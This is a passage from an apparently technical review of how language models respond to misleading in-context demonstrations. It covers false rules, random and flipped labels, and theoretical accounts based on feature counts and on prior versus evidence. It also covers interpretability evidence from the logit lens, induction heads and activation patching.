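The evidence is weak for the overall inverse-scaling trend that Li and colleagues describe. The Reality Rate is flat from 0.6B to 8B, while in-context learning improves by 25 points, and the whole decline of 3.4 points comes from the 14B model. Compared with the 8B model, the 14B model gave fewer correct answers and more that matched neither rule, but it did not follow the false rule more often. The questions also come in groups of five that share a theory, so they are not independent.

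The results for commercial and large open models vary much more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Reality Rate of the six tested, 55.08%, followed by Kimi K3 (44.78%), Qwen3.8-Max (42.39%), GLM-5.3 (40.67%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (37.13%). Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56% and gave the false rule's answer to 82% of the questions. Gemini did much worse than the Qwen3 base models, while the other five did better than any of them. Plotted against capability, the Reality Rates of all ten models might form a rough U with its low point near Qwen3 14B, but the models differ in training and tuning as well as in size.

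It is also partly unclear what counts as a mistake. The user presents the theory as true, gives three examples of it and then asks another question in the same form. A model may answer 24 because the prompt implies that the theory should be applied. The word "actual" in the question suggests that the user wants the true answer, but the user never says that the rule is false. In Redefine, where the prompt also contradicts ordinary knowledge, an answer is wrong if it does *not* follow the prompt.

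A few consistent demonstrations mislead the Qwen3 models far more than a confident statement of the theory does. When Li and colleagues removed the demonstrations from the prompts and kept the statement, the Reality Rate rose by an average of 29.8 points. Removing only the statement raised it by 7.5 points, and removing both raised it by 43.8.

Li and colleagues also searched the later layers of Qwen3 4B for neurons that became more active when the prompt included demonstrations and that pushed the output towards the false answer. They then tested their effect on 209 theories not used in the search, by resetting the neurons to the values they have without demonstrations. Resetting 50 neurons moved the balance between the two answers by 0.069 logits towards the real one, while resetting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers did almost nothing. The shift was in the expected direction,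 but it changed the odds by only about 7%, so these neurons account for very little of the behaviour.

Their training experiments are more relevant to random labels. MetaICL, the method that made GPT-2 Large almost unaffected by random labels, lowered the Reality Rate in all four models they tried. The rate fell by 2 to 5 points in the Qwen3 models and by 16 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Symbol tuning, which trains a model on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels, cut the rate from 27.5% to 9.8% in Qwen3 8B but barely changed it in Llama. The models differ from those in the earlier study, but a training method that protects against random labels evidently does not always protect against a consistent false rule.

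Training can also make a model more resistant without changing its size. Li and colleagues trained models on pairs of prompts in which the demonstrated rule applied to the question in one and not in the other. This raised the Reality Rate from 24.1% to 36.9% for Qwen3 14B and from 20.5% to 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not change it for Qwen3 4B. All three models improved on ICLEval.

### Why the trends differ

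For a prompt to mislead a model into a particular wrong answer, the model has to work out what that answer is and then fail to reject it. Let *c* be the chance that it works out the wrong answer and *r* the chance that it then rejects it. Roughly,

share misled = c × (1 − r)

A false hint states the wrong answer outright, so *c* is close to 1 even in a small model. Only *r* has much room to change, and it tends to rise as models learn more facts. Larger models should therefore usually be less susceptible to false hints, as they were on MMLU.

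A false rule is harder to follow, because the model has to infer it from the demonstrations and apply it to a new case. Both *c* and *r* can then rise with size, and the result depends on which rises first. Suppose that in three models of increasing size *c* is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, while *r* is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The prompt misleads them 18%, 64% and 27% of the time, an inverted U that matches the distractor-task hypothesis. If *r* rises first instead, with values of 0, 0.7 and 0.7, while *c* is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the shares are 40%, 12% and 27%, which form a U. These numbers are invented, but an earlier rise in *r* could explain why the 4B model lost the least performance when Gemma 3 models saw flipped labels on film reviews.

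Unlike false hints, random labels don't point to any particular wrong answer. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that a larger model can lose more performance just because it had gained more from gold labels. So a model that resists false hints because it knows the facts can still have a large label drop on a task where it depends on its demonstrations.

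## Theoretical explanations of the trend and its reversals

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed mathematical account of why larger models lose more performance when their demonstrations contain wrong labels. They argue that a larger model uses more features of its inputs, including some irrelevant to the task, and that each extra feature exposes it to more noise. They prove versions of this for two kinds of very small transformer. However, the noise in their proofs differs from random labels in ways that change the conclusion.

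### A larger model keeps more features

The first small transformer does linear regression, so it predicts a number instead of choosing between labels. Each input x is a list of d numbers, which stand for features of a text. Each task has its own hidden list of weights θ, and the correct label of an input is the weighted sum of its features, y = θ · x. A prompt contains N inputs with their labels, then a new input whose label the model predicts. Every prompt in pretraining has a new θ, so the model can't memorize answers and has to estimate θ from the labeled inputs.

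The model has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention. Its prediction for a new input q is

prediction = (average of y × x over the demonstrations) · Uq

The average shows which features tend to go with high labels. The matrix U turns this average into a prediction, and pretraining sets the values in U. In a real transformer, U would be the product of the key and query weights.

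Shi and colleagues treat the rank r of U as the model's size. The rank is the number of independent directions (combinations of features) the model can use. A model with r = d uses all of them, and a smaller one must omit some.

Their first theorem identifies the directions that the best small model keeps. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along direction i, with the directions in order from most variance to least. The best model of rank r keeps the first r directions and gives each a weight of

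vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

The small model keeps the directions with the most variance and gives all others a weight of zero. The proof splits the loss into one term per direction. Leaving out direction i increases the loss by an amount proportional to λᵢ²vᵢ, which grows with the variance λᵢ, so dropping the lowest-variance directions adds the least loss. The remaining directions have the same weights as in the best full-size model.

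Shi and colleagues compare the high-variance directions to useful words such as "positive" and "negative", and the low-variance ones to words such as "even" and "just". This comparison assumes that the features that vary most in real text are the ones a task needs, which is not guaranteed.

### What each extra feature costs

The test prompt has M demonstrations, and each label contains a random error from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ². If the pretraining prompts were long, the model's expected squared error is approximately

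loss ≈ ‖ξ‖² + (1/M) [(r + 1)‖s‖² + r‖ξ‖² + rσ²]

Here s is the part of θ along the r directions the model keeps, and ξ is the part along the directions it leaves out. The squared lengths ‖s‖² and ‖ξ‖² weight each direction by its variance, so they measure how much of the variation in the correct labels comes from each set of directions. Their sum does not depend on r.

The first term is the signal that the model does not capture, and it shrinks to zero as r grows. The terms in brackets are the error from estimating θ with only M examples. The two that contain s and ξ remain even with perfect labels, because a small sample gives a slightly wrong average in every direction. The last term, rσ²/M, comes from the label noise. With 16 demonstrations, it is 0.25σ² at r = 4 and 4σ² at r = 64.

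To illustrate how these terms combine, suppose a task's correct labels have a variance of 1, and the first four directions account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it. The label noise also has a variance of 1, and the prompt has 16 demonstrations.

| Rank r | Loss, clean labels | Loss, noisy labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
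| 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

The total loss is U-shaped in both columns, with its minimum at rank 4 for clean labels and rank 3 for noisy labels. Under the approximate formula, a direction is worth including only if it accounts for more than 1/15 of the label variance when the labels are clean, or 2/15 when they are this noisy. The fourth direction accounts for 10%, so it is worth including only when the labels are clean.

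The last column corresponds to the label drop, and it only rises. The smallest model does badly on this task with any labels, but noise makes it only slightly worse. The exact formula leads to the same conclusion. Its noise term is σ²/M times the sum of (vᵢλᵢ)² over the directions the model keeps, and adding another squared number can't make a sum smaller. The theorem can therefore explain why strong models lose more than weak ones, but not why the weakest models would lose more than those in the middle.

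Shi and colleagues also consider the special case in which the small model already covers every useful direction. A larger model with rank r′ then has a loss that is higher by about (r′ − r)(‖s‖² + σ²)/M. This holds even when σ² is zero, so the larger model does worse with perfect labels too. But among the Llama models they tested, the larger ones did better with correct labels. The theory can match that result only if some of the signal lies in directions that only the larger model covers, as it does between ranks 1 and 4 in the table.

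They add that the gap in robustness requires two kinds of noise at once. The larger model must have learned features from its pretraining data that don't help with the test task, and the test prompt must contain noise that those features respond to. If either is missing, they expect models of all sizes to be equally robust.

### Counting attention heads instead

Rank is an odd measure of size for a real language model. In Llama 2, for example, the key-query matrix of a single attention head has a rank of at most 128 whether the model has 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The larger models have more heads and layers. The second small transformer that Shi and colleagues study has two layers, and they measure its size by its number of heads.

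Its task is sparse parity classification. Each input has d hidden yes-or-no features, and the label is +1 if two particular features agree and −1 if they differ. The model has to infer from the demonstrations which two features determine the label. In most pretraining tasks, both of these features come from a set of k important features, but in a few tasks at least one comes from outside it.

Write k as 2 to the power ν₁ and d as 2 to the power ν₂. The best model with 2(ν₁ + 1) heads handles only the important features. The best model with 2(ν₂ + 1) heads handles all of them, and the smaller model's heads are a subset of its heads. When both face a task that uses only important features, the average squared noise in the smaller model, divided by that in the larger one, is

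(ν₁ + 1) / (ν₂ + 1)

If 16 of 1,024 features are important, the smaller model has 10 heads and the larger has 22, so the ratio is 5/11. The larger model takes in 2.2 times as much noise but covers 64 times as many features, so the penalty grows slowly with size.

The noise in the parity theorem, which Shi and colleagues call input noise, arises because some irrelevant features in a short prompt will happen to occur more often with one label than with the other. This happens even if every label is correct. The theorem therefore supports their general idea that larger models are more easily distracted, but it is only indirect evidence about the performance lost when labels are random.

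### Random labels are not Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise moves each label up or down but leaves the signal in place, whereas random labels remove the signal. To see how much this matters, one can go back to the regression model and reverse the sign of each label with probability one half. Under the same approximation, the loss then rises by

‖s‖² (1 + 1/M)

Apart from the small correction 1/M, this is the amount of signal the model was using. The formula no longer depends on the number of useless directions. In the invented task, the increase would be 0.43 at rank 1, 0.74 at rank 2, 0.96 at rank 3, and 1.06 at both 4 and 8. It grows while the model gains useful directions and then stays level, so the curve is not U-shaped. This is close to what Pan and colleagues found in language models, where the larger ones lost more because they had gained more from correct labels.

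The Gaussian formula has another problem with random labels. Its noise term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles, but in experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Kossen and colleagues, random labels reduced performance more as the prompt grew longer.

The theory has a larger gap when every label is flipped, because it doesn't explain why small language models tend to ignore flipped labels while large ones tend to follow them. In the regression model, reversing all the labels exactly reverses the prediction at any rank, so even the smallest model would follow flipped labels. In the best parity model, reversing all the labels doesn't change the output at any size. Its heads come in pairs with opposite signs, so the output depends on which features matter and not on the direction of their link to the label. Neither small transformer can reproduce the difference between small and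 large language models because neither has a semantic prior. Their labels, +1 and −1, had no meaning in pretraining beyond the task.

Frei and Vardi (2024) study flipped labels directly in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*. Their linear attention model classifies inputs from two clusters, one per label, whose positions change from task to task. They train it only on clean labels and prove that it still classifies new clean inputs almost perfectly when a fixed share of the demonstration labels, less than half, is wrong. This requires that the clusters be far enough apart and that there be enough demonstrations. The wrong labels cancel only some of the correct ones, and the correct labels left over determine the answer. Under some conditions the model also memorizes the wrong labels and repeats them when given the same inputs again, but this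 doesn't harm its answers on new inputs.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) confirms this by experiment. With 20% of the demonstration labels flipped, the model memorized them and still classified every new input correctly. It also coped with 40%. But the proof only covers noise below one half, because at one half the correct labels are no longer a majority. In a two-label task, random labels are wrong half the time. A model without a prior can therefore be very robust to moderate noise and still have no basis for classifying inputs when labels are random.

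The form of the noise matters in more realistic networks too. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of GPT-2 on regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs. They estimated how large the noise could be before it noticeably affected the model. The threshold was 0.45 for Gaussian noise, 1.10 for uniform noise, and 0.23 for noise that multiplies the label instead of adding to it. Reversing a label's sign multiplies it by −1, so flipped labels resemble one of the two kinds of noise these networks handled worst.

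Cheng and colleagues also trained networks of three sizes on noisy labels. This made them more robust to heavy noise in the test prompt, though the smaller networks benefited less. The smallest also did worse on clean prompts after training on very noisy labels. Shi and colleagues' "pretraining noise", by contrast, consists of useless features and makes larger models less robust. Greater capacity can evidently help or hurt, depending on what a model can learn from its training data.

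### Prior and evidence

An explanation that includes the model's prior can account for reversals. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues describe their results as a competition between semantic priors and the input-label pairs in the prompt. They presume, as does *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, that larger models have stronger priors. If the prior and the response to labels both grow with model size, the result depends on which grows faster.

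Krishna Kumar formalizes in-context learning as a choice between two classifiers, one that has only the task instructions and one that also has the demonstrations. A sum of two influences is easier to work with here than a choice because it allows any mix of the two.

As a simple illustration, let π (not 3.14 here) be the strength of the model's prior for the correct answer, and let w be the weight it gives to the labels in the prompt. For each test item, the model adds π, w times whatever the labels suggest, and a random amount from a standard normal distribution, which represents everything else that varies between items. It answers correctly if the total is above zero.

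Gold labels suggest the correct answer with a strength of 1. The total is then π + w plus the random amount, so the accuracy is

gold accuracy = Φ(π + w)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Random labels suggest nothing on average, but in any one prompt they may lean towards either answer. If this lean also follows a standard normal distribution, it adds w² to the variance of the total, and

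random-label accuracy = Φ(π / √(1 + w²))

Flipped labels point to the wrong answer with a strength of 1, so their formula is Φ(π − w). The next table applies these formulas to two invented series of models.

| Model | π | w | Gold | Random | Label drop | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, weak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 73% | 54% | 19 points | 34% |
| Series A, middle | 1 | 0.5 | 93% | 81% | 12 points | 69% |
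| Series A, strong | 1 | 2 | 99.9% | 67% | 33 points | 16% |
| Series B, weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58% | 54% | 4 points | 50% |
| Series B, middle | 0.5 | 1 | 93% | 64% | 30 points | 31% |
| Series B, strong | 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 92% | 8 points | 84% |

In Series A the label drop is U-shaped. The weak model has almost no prior, so it has little else to use when the labels are random. The middle model has a much stronger prior and gives the labels no more weight (w) than the weak model does, so it loses less. The strong model has the same prior as the middle model but a larger w, so random labels can outweigh a prior that is usually right.

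In Series B, the label drop follows an inverted U as capability increases. The weak model hardly uses the labels, so it loses little accuracy when they are random. The middle model relies heavily on them, and the strong model has a prior that random labels rarely overturn. The middle and strong models have the same accuracy with correct labels as their counterparts in Series A, yet their label drops are very different. Accuracy with correct labels is therefore a poor predictor of the curve's shape.

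The exact numbers depend on the size of the random labels' net effect. If a model gives equal weight to 16 independent random labels, their net effect has a standard deviation of a quarter of the effect of 16 correct ones. Under that assumption, the drops become 19, 9 and 18 points in Series A, and 4, 25 and 2 in Series B. Both series keep the same general shape, though the strong model in Series A now loses about as much as the weak one.

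Real models don't have to follow either series. In the Qwen3 family, Gao and Gao traced one part of the answer margin to word meaning and another to the demonstrations. These parts are close to π and w, respectively. Both grew with model size, but the part from the demonstrations grew faster. When the evidence keeps growing faster than the prior, as it did here, the calculation generally gives a label drop that rises with size. That fits the family's flipped-label results, which show no U.

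### A Bayesian version

A related model with fitted parameters appears in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat flipped labels as a question of belief, in which the language model weighs the ordinary meaning of the labels against the flipped one. After n flipped demonstrations, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the flipped meaning is

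log-odds = b + γn^(1−α) + am

The number b is the prior log-odds, which is negative for a model that expects the ordinary meaning. The evidence from each demonstration depends on γ, and α makes later demonstrations count less than earlier ones. The last term describes steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards one meaning. In that term, m is the size of the push and a is its effect.

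The model becomes more likely than not to give the flipped answer when the log-odds reach zero. This happens at

n* = (−(b + am) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there is no steering, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. A model with a prior of −3 then switches after 9 demonstrations, and one with a prior of −6 switches after 36. If γ is 2 for the second model, it also switches after 9. Models with different priors and different values of γ can therefore switch at the same point, because the switch point n* depends only on the ratio of prior to evidence.

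Bigelow and colleagues tested this on financial news with three sentiment labels, using up to 128 demonstrations and several steering strengths. For steering strengths they left out of the fitting, the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities of the flipped label was 0.96. This is a good fit for a formula with only four parameters, but the data were averages over many prompts, and the formula matches individual prompts less well. Many other S-shaped curves would presumably also correlate strongly with data that rise from near 0 to near 1.

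Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, made that comparison for a similar formula, also with separate terms for the prior and the efficiency of learning. They fitted it and three non-Bayesian formulas to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5% in small models trained from scratch. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning, but that the fits don't prove the models learn this way.

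Neither paper directly shows how the prior and the evidence change with model size when labels are flipped. Bigelow and colleagues did test Llama-3.1-70B on prompts that demonstrate a persona. It adopted the persona after only a few demonstrations, while smaller models often needed more. Either a weaker prior or stronger evidence would have this effect.

The Bayesian account also makes a prediction about random labels, but its developers did not test it because all the labels in their prompts followed one rule. In their model, every label that contradicts a hypothesis counts against it by the same amount. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones contradict each hypothesis, so the evidence nearly cancels. Among 16 random labels, one hypothesis typically has four more labels in its favor than the other, which gives a quarter of the net evidence that 16 flipped labels would. A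 model that reasoned like this would mostly stay with its prior, and would lose much accuracy only if that prior was weak. It could not arrive at a rule like DeepSeek-R1's count of the letter "e", because it considers only two hypotheses.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same kind of reasoning to the number of demonstrations. In its theory, a few demonstrations mainly help a model retrieve a task from pretraining, so wrong labels do little harm as long as the demonstrations still identify the right task. With many demonstrations, the model begins to learn from the input-label pairs, and its error rises as it fits the wrong labels. This matches the larger losses in longer prompts. If larger models also start learning from the pairs after fewer demonstrations, small models given 16 demonstrations could still be retrieving a task while large models are already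 fitting the labels. The loss would then grow with model size even if all the models went through the same two stages.

### What the explanations predict

The next table compares the two main explanations on the findings that least fit a simple size trend. It leaves out the distractor-task hypothesis because random labels contain no competing task.

| Finding | Larger models use more features | Prior and evidence |
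|---|---|---|
| Small models barely respond when every label is flipped | Not explained, since neither small transformer responds differently at different sizes | The prior outweighs the labels (π > w) |
| GPT-3's largest model falls only to chance with flipped labels | A model this large should follow the labels more | On average, the two are about equal (π ≈ w) |
| On SUBJ, models of every size follow flipped labels | Fits the regression model, but then every other task should look the same | There is little prior for these labels (π near 0) |
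| Gemma 3 4B loses less than the 1B and 12B models on several tasks | Not explained, since sensitivity only rises | π grew first, then w |
| Tuning changes the response to flipped labels at a fixed size | No prediction, since size is the only variable | Tuning can change π, w or both |

The prior-and-evidence account fits every row, but it has two adjustable quantities for each model and task, so it could also have fitted the opposite results. For example, part of the GPT-3 result is a floor effect, but the account would still fit it with a small π and a small w.

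The account allows tuning to have several outcomes, and the evidence is mixed. Arora and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but the model still picked up the behaviour from enough demonstrations. In this case, tuning changed only the prior. In the 4B Qwen3 model, however, tuning strengthened the effects of word meaning and demonstrations by about the same factor.

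A better test would measure π and w separately and predict the label drop from them. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the prior, so accuracy with correct demonstrations should be Φ(w). When such labels are random, a model can only guess, so the label drop is Φ(w) − ½. This comes to 19, 19 and 48 points in Series A and 4, 34 and 34 in Series B, and both reversals disappear. If reversals came only from the features that models use, changing the label words should not affect them.

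Existing results with meaningless labels tend to support the prior-and-evidence account. Accuracy with such labels mostly rises with model size, so the accuracy lost when labels are random does too. But the model families in those experiments showed no clear U-shaped trend in this loss with ordinary labels, so the test needs models that do, such as the three from Gemma 3.

π is harder to measure because the relevant prior is the one a model has after recognising the task, and demonstrations help it do that. Accuracy with no demonstrations can therefore be too low an estimate. On short film reviews, Gemma 3 1B scored 48.9% with no demonstrations and 66.9% with eight demonstrations whose labels were flipped. Wrong labels can't have taught it the right answers, so the demonstrations must have helped it recognise a task it already knew how to do.

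Steering is a more direct approach because, in the Bayesian model, it shifts the prior without changing the evidence. Researchers could steer a mid-sized model towards the flipped meaning until its prior matched a smaller model's. If the dip in the middle of a U-shaped curve comes from a strong prior, the mid-sized model should then lose as much performance as the smaller one. To test Shi and colleagues' explanation, researchers could add irrelevant features to the inputs and leave the label words unchanged. If the explanation is right, larger models should lose more performance than smaller ones, even when the labels are correct.

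The accuracies with gold and flipped labels also determine π and w, which can be used to predict the drop with random labels. For the Gemma 3 models on short film reviews, from smallest to largest, π is 0.72, 1.11 and 0.91, and w is 0.28, 0.21 and 0.58. As in Series A, the prior rises before the weight on labels does. The formula then predicts random-label drops of about 9, 5 and 15 points. A measured drop that rose steadily from the 1B model to the 12B model would be evidence against this explanation of the U.

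## Evidence from inside the models

A transformer passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the result of the one before, and the model turns only the last result into an answer. Researchers can read the earlier results to find where wrong labels start to matter. They can also change those results and check whether the answer changes, which is better evidence of cause than reading them alone.

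### Stopping a model early

The usual way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, which treats that layer as if it were the last. It takes the model's internal state h after layer ℓ and applies the model's own final steps to it:

provisional scores = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

LayerNorm rescales the state, and the matrix W turns the rescaled state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Early exiting means taking the answer from these scores and skipping the remaining layers.

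In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested eleven models on 14 classification tasks. The models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters, and three were instruction-tuned. In the main condition, all demonstrations of each class had the same wrong label. With two labels, this means swapping them.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels. The two accuracies then diverged at about the same depth on almost every task. This happened between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J's 28 layers on all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2 7B. The layers after that point tended to raise accuracy when the labels were correct and lower it when they were wrong.

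Random labels produced a similar pattern. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J lost 15 points when labels were random and 28 when all were wrong, and in both cases it did better if it stopped early. For the wrong labels, Halawi and colleagues give average scores for three models:

| Model | Wrong labels, all layers | Wrong labels, stopped early | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, stopped early |
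|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's ten-point gain is clearly more than noise. Part of that gain probably has nothing to do with wrong labels. GPT-J's late layers lowered accuracy by 10.3 points with wrong labels and raised it by 1.5 points with correct ones. If these layers lower accuracy by a fixed amount whatever the labels are, and also move answers towards the labels, which hurts accuracy with wrong labels as much as it helps with correct ones, then the fixed loss is about 4 points and the label effect about 6. A fixed loss would also explain why stopping at the layer where the curves separate often helped even when the labels were correct.

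Halawi and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't seem to affect this pattern. Their best evidence is the Pythia family, in which early exiting beat the full model on 11, 12, 11 and 11 of 16 tasks (including two toy tasks) as size rose from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The effect exists at every size, but these counts don't measure how large it is. In the table, the gain from early exiting is largest in the middle model, and so is the total loss from wrong labels, which is 12, 28 and 16 points across the three models. This inverted U is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL comes from a different developer and had room for at most 20 demonstrations, and the loss grows with the number of demonstrations.

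The answer in the middle layers seems to come from the model's prior. When the labels for film reviews were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", early exiting did no better than guessing on prompts with wrong labels. This fits the prior-and-evidence account, with the prior readable in earlier layers and the prompt's labels taking effect in later ones. The order isn't fixed, though, as GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews rose and then fell across the layers with only ten of the fifteen prompt formats tested.

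### Heads that copy wrong labels

Attention heads are the most likely cause of the decline in accuracy in the late layers. Switching off only the heads in GPT-J's late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing those layers. Switching off the feed-forward blocks in the same layers, which process each position separately, raised it only to 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues suspected a variant of induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had linked to in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. A "false induction head" would do the same with classes of input. Given a new vegetable, it would promote the labels that followed earlier vegetables, even if those labels were all "sport".

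To find such heads, they scored each one by where it directs its attention when the model is about to answer:

score = attention to labels of the same class − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

They computed the scores on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the model's total, to zero. On the 14 real tasks, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstration labels by an average of 39% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while sets of randomly chosen heads had almost no such effect.

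With random labels, removing the same five heads closed an average of 31% of the gap, but results varied widely between tasks. It closed the whole gap on film reviews and about a quarter of it on financial news, but widened it by 29% on medical questions. These percentages are unstable when the gap is small to begin with. In the control test, which removed five random heads, one task at −231% accounts for most of the −19% average.

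Copying can explain why random labels do harm even though they teach no rule. When a head copies the labels of similar reviews and about half of them are wrong, it adds mostly noise to the answer. But more than half of the average gap remained after Halawi and colleagues removed the five heads. They did this only in GPT-J, so the experiment can't show whether larger models copy more.

### When every label is the same

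Liu looked inside two smaller models, using the prompts in which all eight demonstrations have the same wrong label. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% of the time by layer 14 of 16. Liu describes this as the model encoding the correct answer and then overriding it.

There are two reasons to be careful with that description. First, accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% when the labels were correct and balanced, so about half of the decline can't be due to the wrong label. Second, Liu scored only items whose answer was "dog", so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would score 100% without computing the answer. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem on two-label tasks by comparing the correct label's probability with its own median over the dataset, which cancels a constant preference.

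Liu's causal evidence comes from activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into its run on another. In Pythia-1B, Liu took the attention output at the last position from a prompt with balanced, correct labels and inserted it into the run where every label was "cat". The test item was the same in both. Doing this at layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, against 0.443 in the balanced prompt. Recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

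recovery = (patched − uniform) / (balanced − uniform)

Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. The choice of layers matters, since the average over all 560 possible sets of three layers was 18%. Layer 7 was in each of the ten best sets.

The patch shows where information from the demonstrations reaches the answer, but not what that information is. Unlike the uniform prompt, the balanced prompt has correct labels and includes "dog" as a label. Either difference could produce the recovery.

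The results for individual heads were less clear. Patching four of Pythia's 128 heads recovered 88% of the gap, but when Liu switched off the heads that seemed to promote the wrong label most, the model still gave the wrong answer and also did worse on balanced prompts. Other heads can apparently promote the wrong label too. The layers also differ between models of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best three layers recovered only 42% of the gap, and it took five to reach 89%.

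### An objection to Bayesian accounts

Liu argues that these results are inconsistent with theories in which a model uses Bayesian reasoning to infer a hidden task from its prompt. Part of the evidence comes from prompts labelled with a mixture of five short strings, including "foo", "vex" and "orb". No sensible task produces these labels, so Liu expects a Bayesian model to remain uncertain and fall back on sensible answers. Instead, four models put 42–67% of their probability on the five strings and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the words in the label position as the complete list of allowed answers.

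A Bayesian could reply that this list is a reasonable inference. Suppose the hypothesis "the answers are animals" allows for one odd label in ten. Eight odd labels in a row then have a probability of one in a hundred million, so the rival hypothesis that the labels are arbitrary words could become more probable even if it started out very unlikely. Uniform labels are even easier to explain, and Liu accepts that they are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. A single "dog" label rules out the hypothesis that the answer is always "cat", so a Bayesian would expect a sudden change at eight.

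Liu also argues from the order of events inside the model, holding that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. But a Bayesian theory describes how the final answer depends on the prompt, and usually doesn't specify how the layers compute it. A model that started from its prior and added the evidence from the labels later would also find the correct answer first and then discard it.

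A more serious problem for the Bayesian explanation is that one correct demonstration restored the correct answer when it came last but not when it came first. If each demonstration is independent evidence, its position shouldn't matter. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to flipped labels does depend on position, but it gives later demonstrations less weight. A copying mechanism that favours recent labels explains the result more directly.

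### Attention in smaller and larger models

*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is one of two studies that compare attention across model sizes. It tested GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on six classification tasks. When all the labels were wrong instead of correct, average F1 fell by 8.5, 6.5 and 17.9 points respectively. Wang and colleagues describe this as a loss that grows with size, although GPT-2 XL, the middle-sized model, lost least. The difference between the two GPT-2 models is small compared with the variation in the scores, so it is weak evidence that the loss first falls and then rises with size.

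To explain the larger loss in GPT-J, Wang and colleagues measured the attention that models gave to the label words in film-review prompts with five demonstrations. They replaced the correct labels with wrong ones one at a time, which produced six versions of the prompt, and computed a ratio of the attention given to the different labels in each version. The standard deviation of this ratio across the versions was 0.014 in GPT-2 Large, 0.031 in GPT-2 XL and 0.051 in GPT-J. They infer that small models give about the same attention to correct and wrong labels, while larger models can distinguish them.

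Six numbers per model on one dataset are limited evidence for that conclusion. GPT-J's ratio didn't rise or fall steadily as more labels were made wrong. It rose from 0.370 to 0.428 as the first two labels changed, dropped to 0.297 with the third and ended at 0.316. Wang and colleagues also warn that the scores are not comparable between models, and they used a different prompt layout for GPT-J.

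Shi and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They joined an irrelevant sentence to a film review and measured the attention between the label and each sentence in the final layer, over 100 prompts. The smaller model attended mainly to the review, while the larger one attended to both sentences. This agrees with their theory that larger models use more features, including useless ones. They tested both correct and flipped labels but drew no conclusion about the difference, so the result is better evidence about irrelevant text than about wrong labels. Their measure also combines all the attention heads in the layer, so the larger model's values could be higher simply because it has more heads.

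Attention scores are weak evidence of what causes a model's answer. A score measures how much a head reads from a position, but the head may use what it reads to make a label more likely or less likely, or for something unrelated to the answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the heads most involved in recognising a task attend to the demonstration labels, while those most involved in learning the link between inputs and labels attend mainly to the new input. More attention to labels could therefore mean that a model is identifying which answers are allowed, while making little use of which label belongs to which review.

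In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted one demonstration at a time and compared how strongly each attention head attended to it with how much the head's output changed. The two were weakly correlated.

### Removing heads from models of different sizes

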